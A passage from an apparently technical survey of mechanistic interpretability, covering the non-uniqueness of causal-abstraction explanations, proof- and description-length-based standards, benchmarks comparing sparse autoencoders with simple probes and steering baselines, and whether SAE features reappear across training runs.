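The choice of map also affected which layers seemed to contain the variables. On a task like the one with four shapes, linear maps found L and R easily in the early layers but did much worse in the third. With the more powerful map, this difference between layers disappeared. A researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the network no longer keeps track of L and R in the third layer, when it may just store them in a form that linear maps can't find.

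Researchers can therefore restrict themselves to linear maps and risk missing some of the computation, or allow complex maps and risk finding algorithms that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise. They advise researchers to use linear maps when they have reason to believe the relevant features are linear, but causal abstraction was supposed to help researchers find out how networks represent features.

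### Replies to the non-uniqueness results

A sensible response is to require that a map work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their powerful map failed, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. Their maps did generalise to other unseen test data, though, so this requirement would catch only some false matches. Another useful check is to run the same map on an untrained network. If it scores 100% there, a score of 100% on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

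Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, since it may be enough for it to be useful for a given purpose, as Williams and colleagues argue about decompositions. They compare the situation to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because physicists can translate between the two formulations, and nobody has shown that the thousands of readings of the XOR network can be translated into one another. The copying circuits do pass a similar test, since researchers can exchange their parts without changing the result.

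Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the opposite view, that a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers are trying to extract. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations at each layer, which rules out explanations that get only the outputs right. But to compare a step such as "the first pair matches" with an activation, which is a list of numbers, we need a map between them, so we again have to decide which maps to allow.

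### Testing what an explanation leaves out

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing, which tests whether the details an explanation leaves out affect a network's performance. If the hypothesis is that a group of activations stores only one property of the input, a researcher replaces those activations with ones from a random input that has the same value of that property. Activations with no role in the hypothesis can come from any input. The more of its performance the network keeps after these replacements, the better the hypothesis. However, the method does not itself reward simplicity. A hypothesis that treats every input as a special case passes without explaining anything, because it permits no replacements.

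Another of Yavuz's experiments shows why replacing activations is a better test than deleting them. He found 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on this constant signal, but there was no sign that the signal contained information about any particular city.

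Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard. They use an explanation of a network to prove that its accuracy can't fall below some level, even if everything the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible. A good explanation should make the proof short and the guaranteed accuracy high.

The researchers tried this on 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The explanation was that the model attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 made the model attend to it about 3.4 times as much. They wrote 102 kinds of proof, which relied on this explanation to different degrees. The table gives averages for three of them.

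| Proof | How it uses the explanation | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Not at all: it runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | About 140 trillion |
| Cubic | It checks the attention and copying paths separately, on far fewer inputs | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | It also uses the details of how attention grows with the size of a number | 70.2% | About 2 million |

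The explanation saves a lot of computation but weakens the guarantee. Gross and colleagues also found that an explanation's faithfulness affects the guarantee when proof length stays the same. Some of the proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to, and guarantees tended to be higher for those of the 151 models where this was closer to the truth.

The main difficulty is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. If we replace several parts of a network with simple approximations, the combined error may be tiny in practice because the individual errors partly cancel out. A proof has to allow for the worst combination unless it shows why that combination can't happen. In one case, the worst possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often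 no short reason why such errors stay small.

Later work has extended the method, but not to models close to the frontier. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that proofs for networks trained on modular addition and related operations also give useful guarantees, and that more detailed explanations give better ones. It says the main obstacle to larger models is that the proofs have to be written by hand, which is a clear case of a labour bottleneck. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, automate a narrower kind of proof. They calculate how far an SAE's reconstruction can be from the real activations when someone swaps words for synonyms, and show that a different training method can reduce the gap considerably. More computing power and engineering may well improve these guarantees, but good reconstruction wouldn't show that the latents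 are the right parts.

### Surprise accounting and description length

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, thinks proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes heuristic explanations instead. In a heuristic explanation, we assume there is no hidden structure until someone points it out. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but that is a reasonable estimate if we know of no pattern in them.

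Surprise accounting measures the quality of such an explanation in bits, by adding the surprise of the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once we have it. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

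Suppose we notice that the last gate is an OR. This costs one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each TRUE now carries log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, of surprise. The total is

1 + 256 × 0.415 ≈ 107 bits

The bottom half of the circuit is an exact negation of the top half. Pointing out the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits, the matching pairs of AND and OR gates take 7, and the last gate takes 1. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains and the total is 23 bits.

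The full explanation depends on the pattern of NOT gates, but by itself the pattern reduces the total only from 107.25 to 107.17 bits. If developers use surprise as a reward for AI researchers, a system that looks for quick improvements might therefore abandon the right idea.

Surprise accounting is closely related to description length, the number of bits needed to state an explanation and everything it leaves unexplained. Consider a model that has given 1,000 yes-or-no answers, with "yes" and "no" equally common and no obvious pattern. Recording them directly takes 1,000 bits. Explanation A takes 200 bits to state and gets 10% of the answers wrong, while B takes 450 bits and gets 1% wrong. To recover the exact answers, we also have to record where each explanation fails. With n answers and an error rate of e, the total is approximately

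length of explanation + n × H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H(0.1) is about 0.469 and H(0.01) is about 0.081. A therefore takes 200 + 469 = 669 bits and B takes 450 + 81 = 531, so B is better despite being more than twice as long. The ranking changes with the number of answers:

| Answers | No explanation | A | B | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 247 bits | 458 bits | No explanation |
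| 500 | 500 bits | 434 bits | 490 bits | A |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 669 bits | 531 bits | B |

With 100 answers, neither explanation is worth its length, and the best available description is a list of the answers. ARC similarly concludes that a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that memorises facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

We can also use description length to deal with Sutter and colleagues' complicated maps, by counting the map as part of the explanation. A map with 1,000 parameters, at 8 bits each, would add 8,000 bits and make both A and B far too long. The map could still shorten the total description if it helped explain a million answers. Linear maps would add length too, because a direction through 1,000 activations also takes 1,000 numbers to write down.

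Description length has two problems as an agreed standard. First, it depends on the language the explanation is written in. If a language has a short name for some operation that A uses repeatedly, A might shrink by 150 bits, enough to put it ahead of B at 1,000 answers. With a million answers, the difference in error rates would outweigh any such change. Second, the shortest description of a network's outputs may leave out how the network produces them. "Always TRUE" describes the output of ARC's circuit perfectly in a few bits, but doesn't explain why these particular gates give that result. Some researchers who decompose a network's weights use description length as a training goal, and they also have to decide what the description should cover.

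ARC has since looked for a standard tied more directly to prediction. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, describes a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, which says that if we can estimate something about a network by running it on random inputs, a method that works from the network's structure should be able to do at least as well. An explanation would be adequate if it supported estimates of this quality. ARC has been working on this for simple networks with random weights. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, the goal is estimates that are certifiably as accurate as sampling.

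### Plurality or a missing criterion?

Little of this seems to come from confusion about words. Méloux and colleagues fixed the network, the behaviour and the standard of success in advance, and Sutter and colleagues worked from an exact definition. The XOR result is also hard to reconcile with the view that labour is the only limit. The researchers knew every weight and checked every circuit, about as much work as anyone could do on so small a network, and still didn't arrive at one answer.

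Accepting more than one explanation is reasonable for the copying circuits, because the differences between the circuits didn't affect the computation. But an algorithm that fits a network with random weights can't be a correct explanation of how that network does the task, even if it scores 100%, because the network can't do the task. Researchers lack a criterion for ruling out such explanations, but they could probably agree on part of one. Few would object to a rule that a map must work on new inputs and do clearly better on a trained network than on an untrained one.

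Researchers will find it harder to agree on how to choose between equally accurate explanations. None of the 85 XOR circuits makes errors, so description length can separate them only by how long they take to state, and this is where the choice of language matters most. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate in their experiments. Researchers could settle ties by convention, but this wouldn't show that the network works the way the chosen explanation describes.

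## Experiments comparing sparse autoencoders with simple baselines

Researchers can't always use accuracy to choose between explanations, but they can also test whether an explanation is useful. For SAEs, this means checking whether an SAE does a task, such as spotting harmful requests, better than existing methods. Three teams published such comparisons in early 2025, and SAEs did worse in almost all of them. Later work has changed this conclusion for steering, but much less for detection.

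### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful user requests. They expected SAE-based probes to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training data, such as a difference in punctuation. A probe that can use only a few latents, each with a clear meaning, should be less likely to do so.

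The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. The team disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. They also turned some harmful-looking prompts into innocent ones, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks.

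The team measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. Probes based on a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes that combined five or more latents did much better, and with about 20 they were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but they did worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

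The team then checked whether the SAEs' training caused the gap. The original SAEs had not been trained on the model's chat replies, so the team trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs on chat data alone worked about as well. The team also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction, x̂, instead of the original activation, x. This lowered AUROC by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones (0.039 with the SAE they had trained further). The reconstruction therefore lacked some of the information the probe needed.

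An SAE can lose such information and still reconstruct activations well. If w is the probe's direction, then

w·x = w·x̂ + w·(x − x̂)

Suppose an activation has length 10 and the reconstruction error has length 2. The squared error is 4 out of 100, so by the usual measure the SAE has kept 96% of the activation. But if harmful and harmless prompts differ only in the missing part, the error contains all the information a probe could use to tell them apart. The reconstruction loss treats all directions alike, so training doesn't favor keeping this one.

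The SAEs also helped the team find a flaw in the training data. One of the latents that best separated the two training datasets seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison. This presumably helped the ordinary probe to generalise, so the final scores understate what the SAEs contributed.

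### Adding SAE probes to the toolkit

Harmful intent might be a bad task for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline made the front page and whether one sentence follows from another. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two answers. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the original activations, including logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and a small neural network.

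With so many SAEs to try, one of them will beat the baselines on some test by luck. The researchers avoided this by picking the method that did best on a validation set and then using only that method on the test set. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes among the options, and called it the "quiver of arrows" approach. An extra option can make the result worse. For example, suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both sets, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation set and 0.88 on the test set. Adding the SAE probe to the options would then lower the test score from 0.90 to 0.88.

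With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The SAE probes still brought no meaningful improvement when the researchers made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples or putting 95% of the examples in one class. They also didn't help when up to half of the training labels were wrong. In that test, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression because the validation labels were unreliable too.

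On eight further tasks, the test inputs differed systematically from the training inputs, and logistic regression usually performed better. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on a French translation, because it doesn't respond to the French phrase at all. The latent picks out something real in the activations, but that is the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

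The choice of baseline also mattered. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Most of Kantamneni and colleagues' probes used only the end of the text, and the SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. When the team let the SAE probes use the whole text, on 60 of the tasks, their win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes were also given a good way to use the whole text. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team's own account of the project, reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline.

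The researchers compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs achieved better reconstruction at the same sparsity over this period, but probing performance rose only slightly, and the trend wasn't statistically significant. The conceptual view predicts this pattern. However, the results varied so much between SAEs that the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

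### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods at detecting concepts and steering. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, from existing automatic labels for SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly stood for it. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, and the methods that learn from labelled data received 144 examples per concept. The detection test included difficult cases, in which a word related to the concept appeared in another sense.

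For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards a concept. Another language model then rated the answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. The table shows averages over the four layers for some of the methods.

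| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, with the latent chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, with the latent chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
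| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

Difference in means, a very simple method, outperformed the SAEs on both tasks. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction.

The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries, but choosing the latent with labelled examples closed about nine-tenths of the gap to the best method. The dictionaries often contained a suitable latent, so much of the detection problem came from automatic labels that pointed to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues also partly blame these labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. But we can't learn much about a model's internals from detection on this benchmark, because a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

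Choosing the latent with labelled examples did not improve steering. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, was even worse at steering than the SAEs. A direction that detects a concept well can still be a poor way to produce it, so low steering scores aren't specific to SAEs.

### Better labels and better steering

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. They labelled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", instead of asking a language model to guess what each latent means. A latent counted as predicting a tag if the share of a post's tokens (words and pieces of words) on which it was active was above a threshold. They matched each latent to the tag whose posts it picked out most reliably, after correcting for some tags being more common than others. They dropped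 tags that appeared on fewer than 50 posts and latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

They tested these latents in Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 by fixing the latent at a high value while the model answered AxBench-style instructions. They added the SAE's original reconstruction error back in so that only the chosen latent changed. On several forums, the SAEs scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. There, LoRA had averaged about 0.6 on this model and the SAEs less than 0.2. Prompting was still better overall, but the SAEs had mostly caught up on the rating for including the concept. When they turned up the "alcohol" latent and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The overall score for this answer, based on the judge's ratings, was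 1.5.

Some of the improvement came from picking better latents, and some from describing them better. The selected latents beat random ones even when the researchers scored both by their old automatic labels. Leaving out the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so latents chosen only by when they are active usually had the matching effect on what the model wrote. This surprised Jørgensen and Hansen, since a latent can correlate with a topic without influencing it. This result is fairly good evidence that the new labels are roughly accurate.

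The comparison with LoRA is less reliable. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and didn't run LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, possibly because the labels are simpler, and LoRA might have too. AxBench sampled its concepts at random from the label list, whereas the new experiment kept only the best matches. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one steering strength for every latent, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this probably doesn't explain the difference in results. The approach didn't work well on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs.

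The judge also made mistakes. Turning up a "training" latent produced a drawing of a house made of the word "hypertrophy", the technical term for muscle growth, and the judge rated the concept as absent. Errors like this would make the SAEs look worse than they are. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen see this kind of steering as controlled damage to the model, more suitable for research than for products.

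SAEs still do worse than simple methods in other recent tests. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark in which researchers steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language. Difference in means scored 84.5 when calculated from the original activations and 42.3 from SAE latents. The two scores come from different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

Researchers have also found better ways of using SAEs to suppress knowledge, such as facts relevant to biological weapons. Early attempts held down the relevant latents on every input and gave mixed results. Newer systems first check whether the input concerns the forbidden topic and intervene only if it does, which avoids unnecessary damage. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, such a gain may come from the system that decides when to intervene, so we can't credit it to the SAE until someone tests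 a rival method with the same system.

Results can depend heavily on small details of a test. In one experiment in the survey, an intervention on sentiment circuits in Gemma-2-2B improved classification by about 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another. A single good or bad score is therefore weak evidence about SAEs in general.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the negative results come from using SAEs for the wrong tasks. In detection, steering and suppression, the researcher chooses the concept beforehand, and good methods already exist for acting on it. A supervised probe can use the whole activation, while an SAE's reconstruction contains less information. Prompting works because companies train their models to follow instructions. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for finding out which concept matters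 when the researcher couldn't have said so beforehand. The concept itself may be a familiar one, such as surprise.

They support this with two kinds of task. The first is generating hypotheses about a collection of texts, such as which concepts make people click on a headline or distinguish the two parties' speeches in Congress. An SAE trained on headlines produced latents for protests, economic inequality and "how to" questions, among many others. One trained on speeches had latents for the national debt, criticism of Congress for doing nothing, and people named Katie or Kathryn. A researcher can check which of these predict clicks or party. A linear probe trained to predict clicks would give a single direction, not a list of candidate concepts. The second kind of task is finding out what a language model represents as it works, for instance when it has just written the first line of a poem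 or is adding two numbers.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits the evidence well, and it fits DeepMind's experience, since nobody on that team had thought to look for question marks. But the headline and speech tasks are about texts, not about how a network computes. A latent could reveal that people click on stories about protests even if the language model never used that latent. Smith and colleagues note that researchers could use an SAE for one model to find flaws in a dataset meant for another. These successes make SAEs more useful to social scientists and to anyone cleaning data, but they don't show that latents are the right parts for explaining a network. The poem and arithmetic tasks are more relevant to that question.

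Researchers who use SAEs to discover things also need to compare them with baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find a flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, in which the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They then applied an ordinary probe to 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation, so they could have found the same flaw with the probe. In a discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks reported that a simple search of the training data was a good baseline in an exercise where his team audited a model. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that it was still unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that don't look inside the model.

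Marks would put only about 35% of interpretability's expected value on finding problems that nobody anticipated. He puts more weight on problems that researchers know about but can't isolate with labelled data. Suppose a classifier predicts people's jobs from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender. If every nurse in the data is a woman and every professor is a man, labelling the data can't separate gender from profession, so we can't train a probe for just one of them. With an SAE, we can read the labels of the latents that the classifier uses and delete the ones about gender. Marks and his colleagues did this successfully on a real dataset. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but still expects the approach to help where no such shortcut exists.

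### Are the concepts to blame?

Comparisons with baselines directly measure only whether an SAE helps with a practical task. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat this as a separate question from whether the SAE's latents are parts that the model uses, so a poor result alone doesn't show that the concept of a feature is confused.

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for their result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't isolate it. Or it may be such a combination, but their SAEs learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. The SAEs may also have represented accidental patterns in the data as clearly as the real signal, so that training a sparse probe didn't favor the signal. They suspected a mixture of these. Their result and similar ones from other groups led the team to make SAE research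 a lower priority, but they said that fundamental problems are extremely hard to tell apart from fixable ones.

Poor training explains part of the failure, since more suitable training data closed half the gap. The other half remained after the team tried several ways of training on chat data. A better training method may still exist, but this result makes it less likely that one small adjustment would have made SAEs succeed.

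The choice of task is a more serious problem for the inference. Marks argues that even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a probe restricted to a few of them might generalise no better than an ordinary one. He thinks the experiments tested whether classifiers benefit from using a few sensible concepts, which is a different question from whether SAEs find such concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even the "true" features might give a probe only a mild advantage, and Smith and colleagues became less sure of their original prediction. A DeepMind researcher replied to Marks that a close second would have been fine, but that a clear gap suggests the SAE hadn't found the right concept. That reply is reasonable for harmful intent, which a safety team needs to detect whichever theory of features is right, but it leaves open whether the SAE or the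 model lacked the concept.

Labelled data can also favour probes unfairly, because a probe is trained to match the labels. A commenter in the same discussion imagined a model with its own concept, "schmarmful intent", that nearly always agrees with the benchmark's definition of harmful intent. An SAE that found this concept would lose to a probe trained on the benchmark, even though the SAE had described the model correctly. We would need to know about schmarmful intent to predict what the model will do, so the commenter suggested a fairer test in which both methods predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse. DeepMind deliberately labelled prompts without regard to whether the model refused them.

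One result from Kantamneni and colleagues supports this complaint. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent's classifications often differed from the official labels and seemed to be correct. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the models' majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe, which had been trained on the wrong labels. But bad labels can't explain everything. DeepMind's probe scored 0.999 on datasets and jailbreaks that weren't in its training data, so it can't have been fitting only the quirks of one dataset.

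The probe's success is also evidence for part of the theory behind SAEs. A direction in Gemma's activations separates harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. But using sparsity to find that direction without labels failed. The direction might be a single feature that the SAE missed, or a mixture of many features that works well as a classifier. Researchers can't decide which without some agreement on what makes a direction a feature. The conceptual problem here is therefore how to define a feature, and the SAEs' poor performance doesn't show that features don't exist.

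The evidence on steering so far favours the labour view. Sixteen months after AxBench reported a low score that seemed to count against SAEs in general, two researchers greatly improved on it with SAEs from the same public collection and the same idea of a feature. Their SAEs were sparser and came from different layers, but they found that the extra sparsity made little difference. They also used better labels and more careful selection, and for most forums the procedure took less than a day on one server. The evidence on detection gives the conceptual view more support, because improvements in reconstruction between late 2023 and the end of 2024 didn't clearly lead to better probes. However, a commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* pointed out that the study used the same layer for every task. If a model represents a concept with a few latents at some other layer, using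 the wrong layer will hurt a sparse probe more than an ordinary one.

Lamsiyah and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate some of these explanations. Researchers would test combinations of SAE dictionaries, methods for selecting latents, and rules for when to intervene. They would compare these with ordinary probes and steering directions given the same labels and the same amount of tuning. This would take a lot of work but no new concepts. If the SAEs lost under every combination, the problem would probably be the directions in their dictionaries. Researchers would then want to know whether those directions come from the model or from chance effects of a particular training run.

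## Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features twice

A setting called the random seed determines the random numbers in an SAE's matrices at the start of training. If the latents in the finished dictionary come from the language model, the seed shouldn't change them much. Researchers have tested this by retraining SAEs with one thing changed, such as the seed, the number of latents or the amount of data, and comparing the dictionaries.

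### Changing the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed.

Latents have no natural order, so the researchers needed a way to match them across the two SAEs. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is its direction in the dictionary. An algorithm paired the latents of the two SAEs to make their decoder vectors as similar as possible on average, then did the same for the encoder vectors. The researchers measured similarity with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for random vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions. They counted a latent as shared if it had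 the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. This threshold allows angles of up to about 45 degrees, so the vectors of shared latents can still point in noticeably different directions.

The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

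Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict fairly well when the latent would be active. Its counterpart in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only that other SAE would probably have missed the citation feature.

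Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. The reduction is evidence against the strong feature hypothesis, since Lewis Smith had suggested that wide or well-tuned SAEs should converge if the hypothesis were true. Paulo and Belrose also learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Latents that seem to persist from one layer to the next in that collection may therefore be similar partly because of the shared seed.

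### What unstable latents have in common

A latent can fail to reappear because the second SAE didn't learn what it represents, or because that SAE represents the same thing with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 to find out which is more common. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder vector whose cosine similarity to that latent's was at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, probably in part because the dictionaries were half the size and the encoder vectors didn't have to match.

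About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Deleting unstable latents did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than deleting stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable latents to make up for their being active less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

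Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. They planted 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions describe a plane equally well, and each SAE learned a different one. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way.

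This kind of instability is a problem for researchers who want to label the region's parts one by one. As with the weekday circle, nothing in the data favours one set of labels over another. Researchers who just want to remove everything in the region can use any of the dictionaries.

### Changing the dictionary size

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs of different sizes find the same features. The paper calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (the units don't break down into smaller ones). Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set.

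The researchers tested completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call SAE stitching. If an added latent reduces the reconstruction error, it contains information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error grows, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the new latent duplicates it, so the researchers swap the overlapping latents instead. Cosine similarity was a good guide to which case applied, since latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE usually improved it.

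Of the 1,536 latents in an SAE for GPT-2, 657 had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's reconstructions were considerably worse on text containing this phrase, so it had missed something rather than just describing it more coarsely.

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and described each of the original 49,152 latents as a combination of about four of its own. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's components picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

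This is good evidence that many latents are mixtures, but not that the meta-SAE found their true components. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. It also had its own dictionary size and sparsity setting, so a different meta-SAE might well break the Einstein latent into different components.

Leask and colleagues found that larger SAEs don't only split latents from smaller ones into more specific latents. Some latents in larger SAEs also combine several from smaller ones, like the latents for coloured shapes in Smith's example. Differences between sizes would be harmless if a larger SAE only added detail by splitting latents. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task.

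### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a larger SAE replaces a broad latent with several narrower ones. Leask and colleagues cite a case in which a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. The narrower latents together still cover the original category, though the split may be inconvenient.

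Absorption is more misleading. Suppose an SAE has a latent for words starting with S that is active on "sun", "seven" and "stone" but not on "snake". A more specific latent for "snake" represents the initial S in that word instead.

Training favors this because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Let s be the model's direction for "starts with S" and n its direction for "snake", and suppose they are perpendicular and have length 1. If we ignore the words' other properties, the activation for "sun" is s and the activation for "snake" is s + n. The table compares an SAE that keeps the two properties separate with one whose "snake" latent points along s + n.

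| Dictionary | Active latents for "sun" | Active latents for "snake" | Penalty for "snake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | S at 1 | S at 1, snake at 1 | 2λ |
| Absorbed | S at 1 | Snake at 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The coefficient is 1.41 because s + n has length √2, while decoder columns have length 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the absorbed version. An ordinary encoder can produce this version if the S latent computes ReLU((s − n)·x), which is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "snake". A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but training still favors absorption because using one latent instead of two leaves room for another.

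Absorption doesn't come from a lack of data, so we shouldn't expect more data to fix it. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. More data didn't consistently reduce absorption, and the SAEs trained on less data often had less of it.

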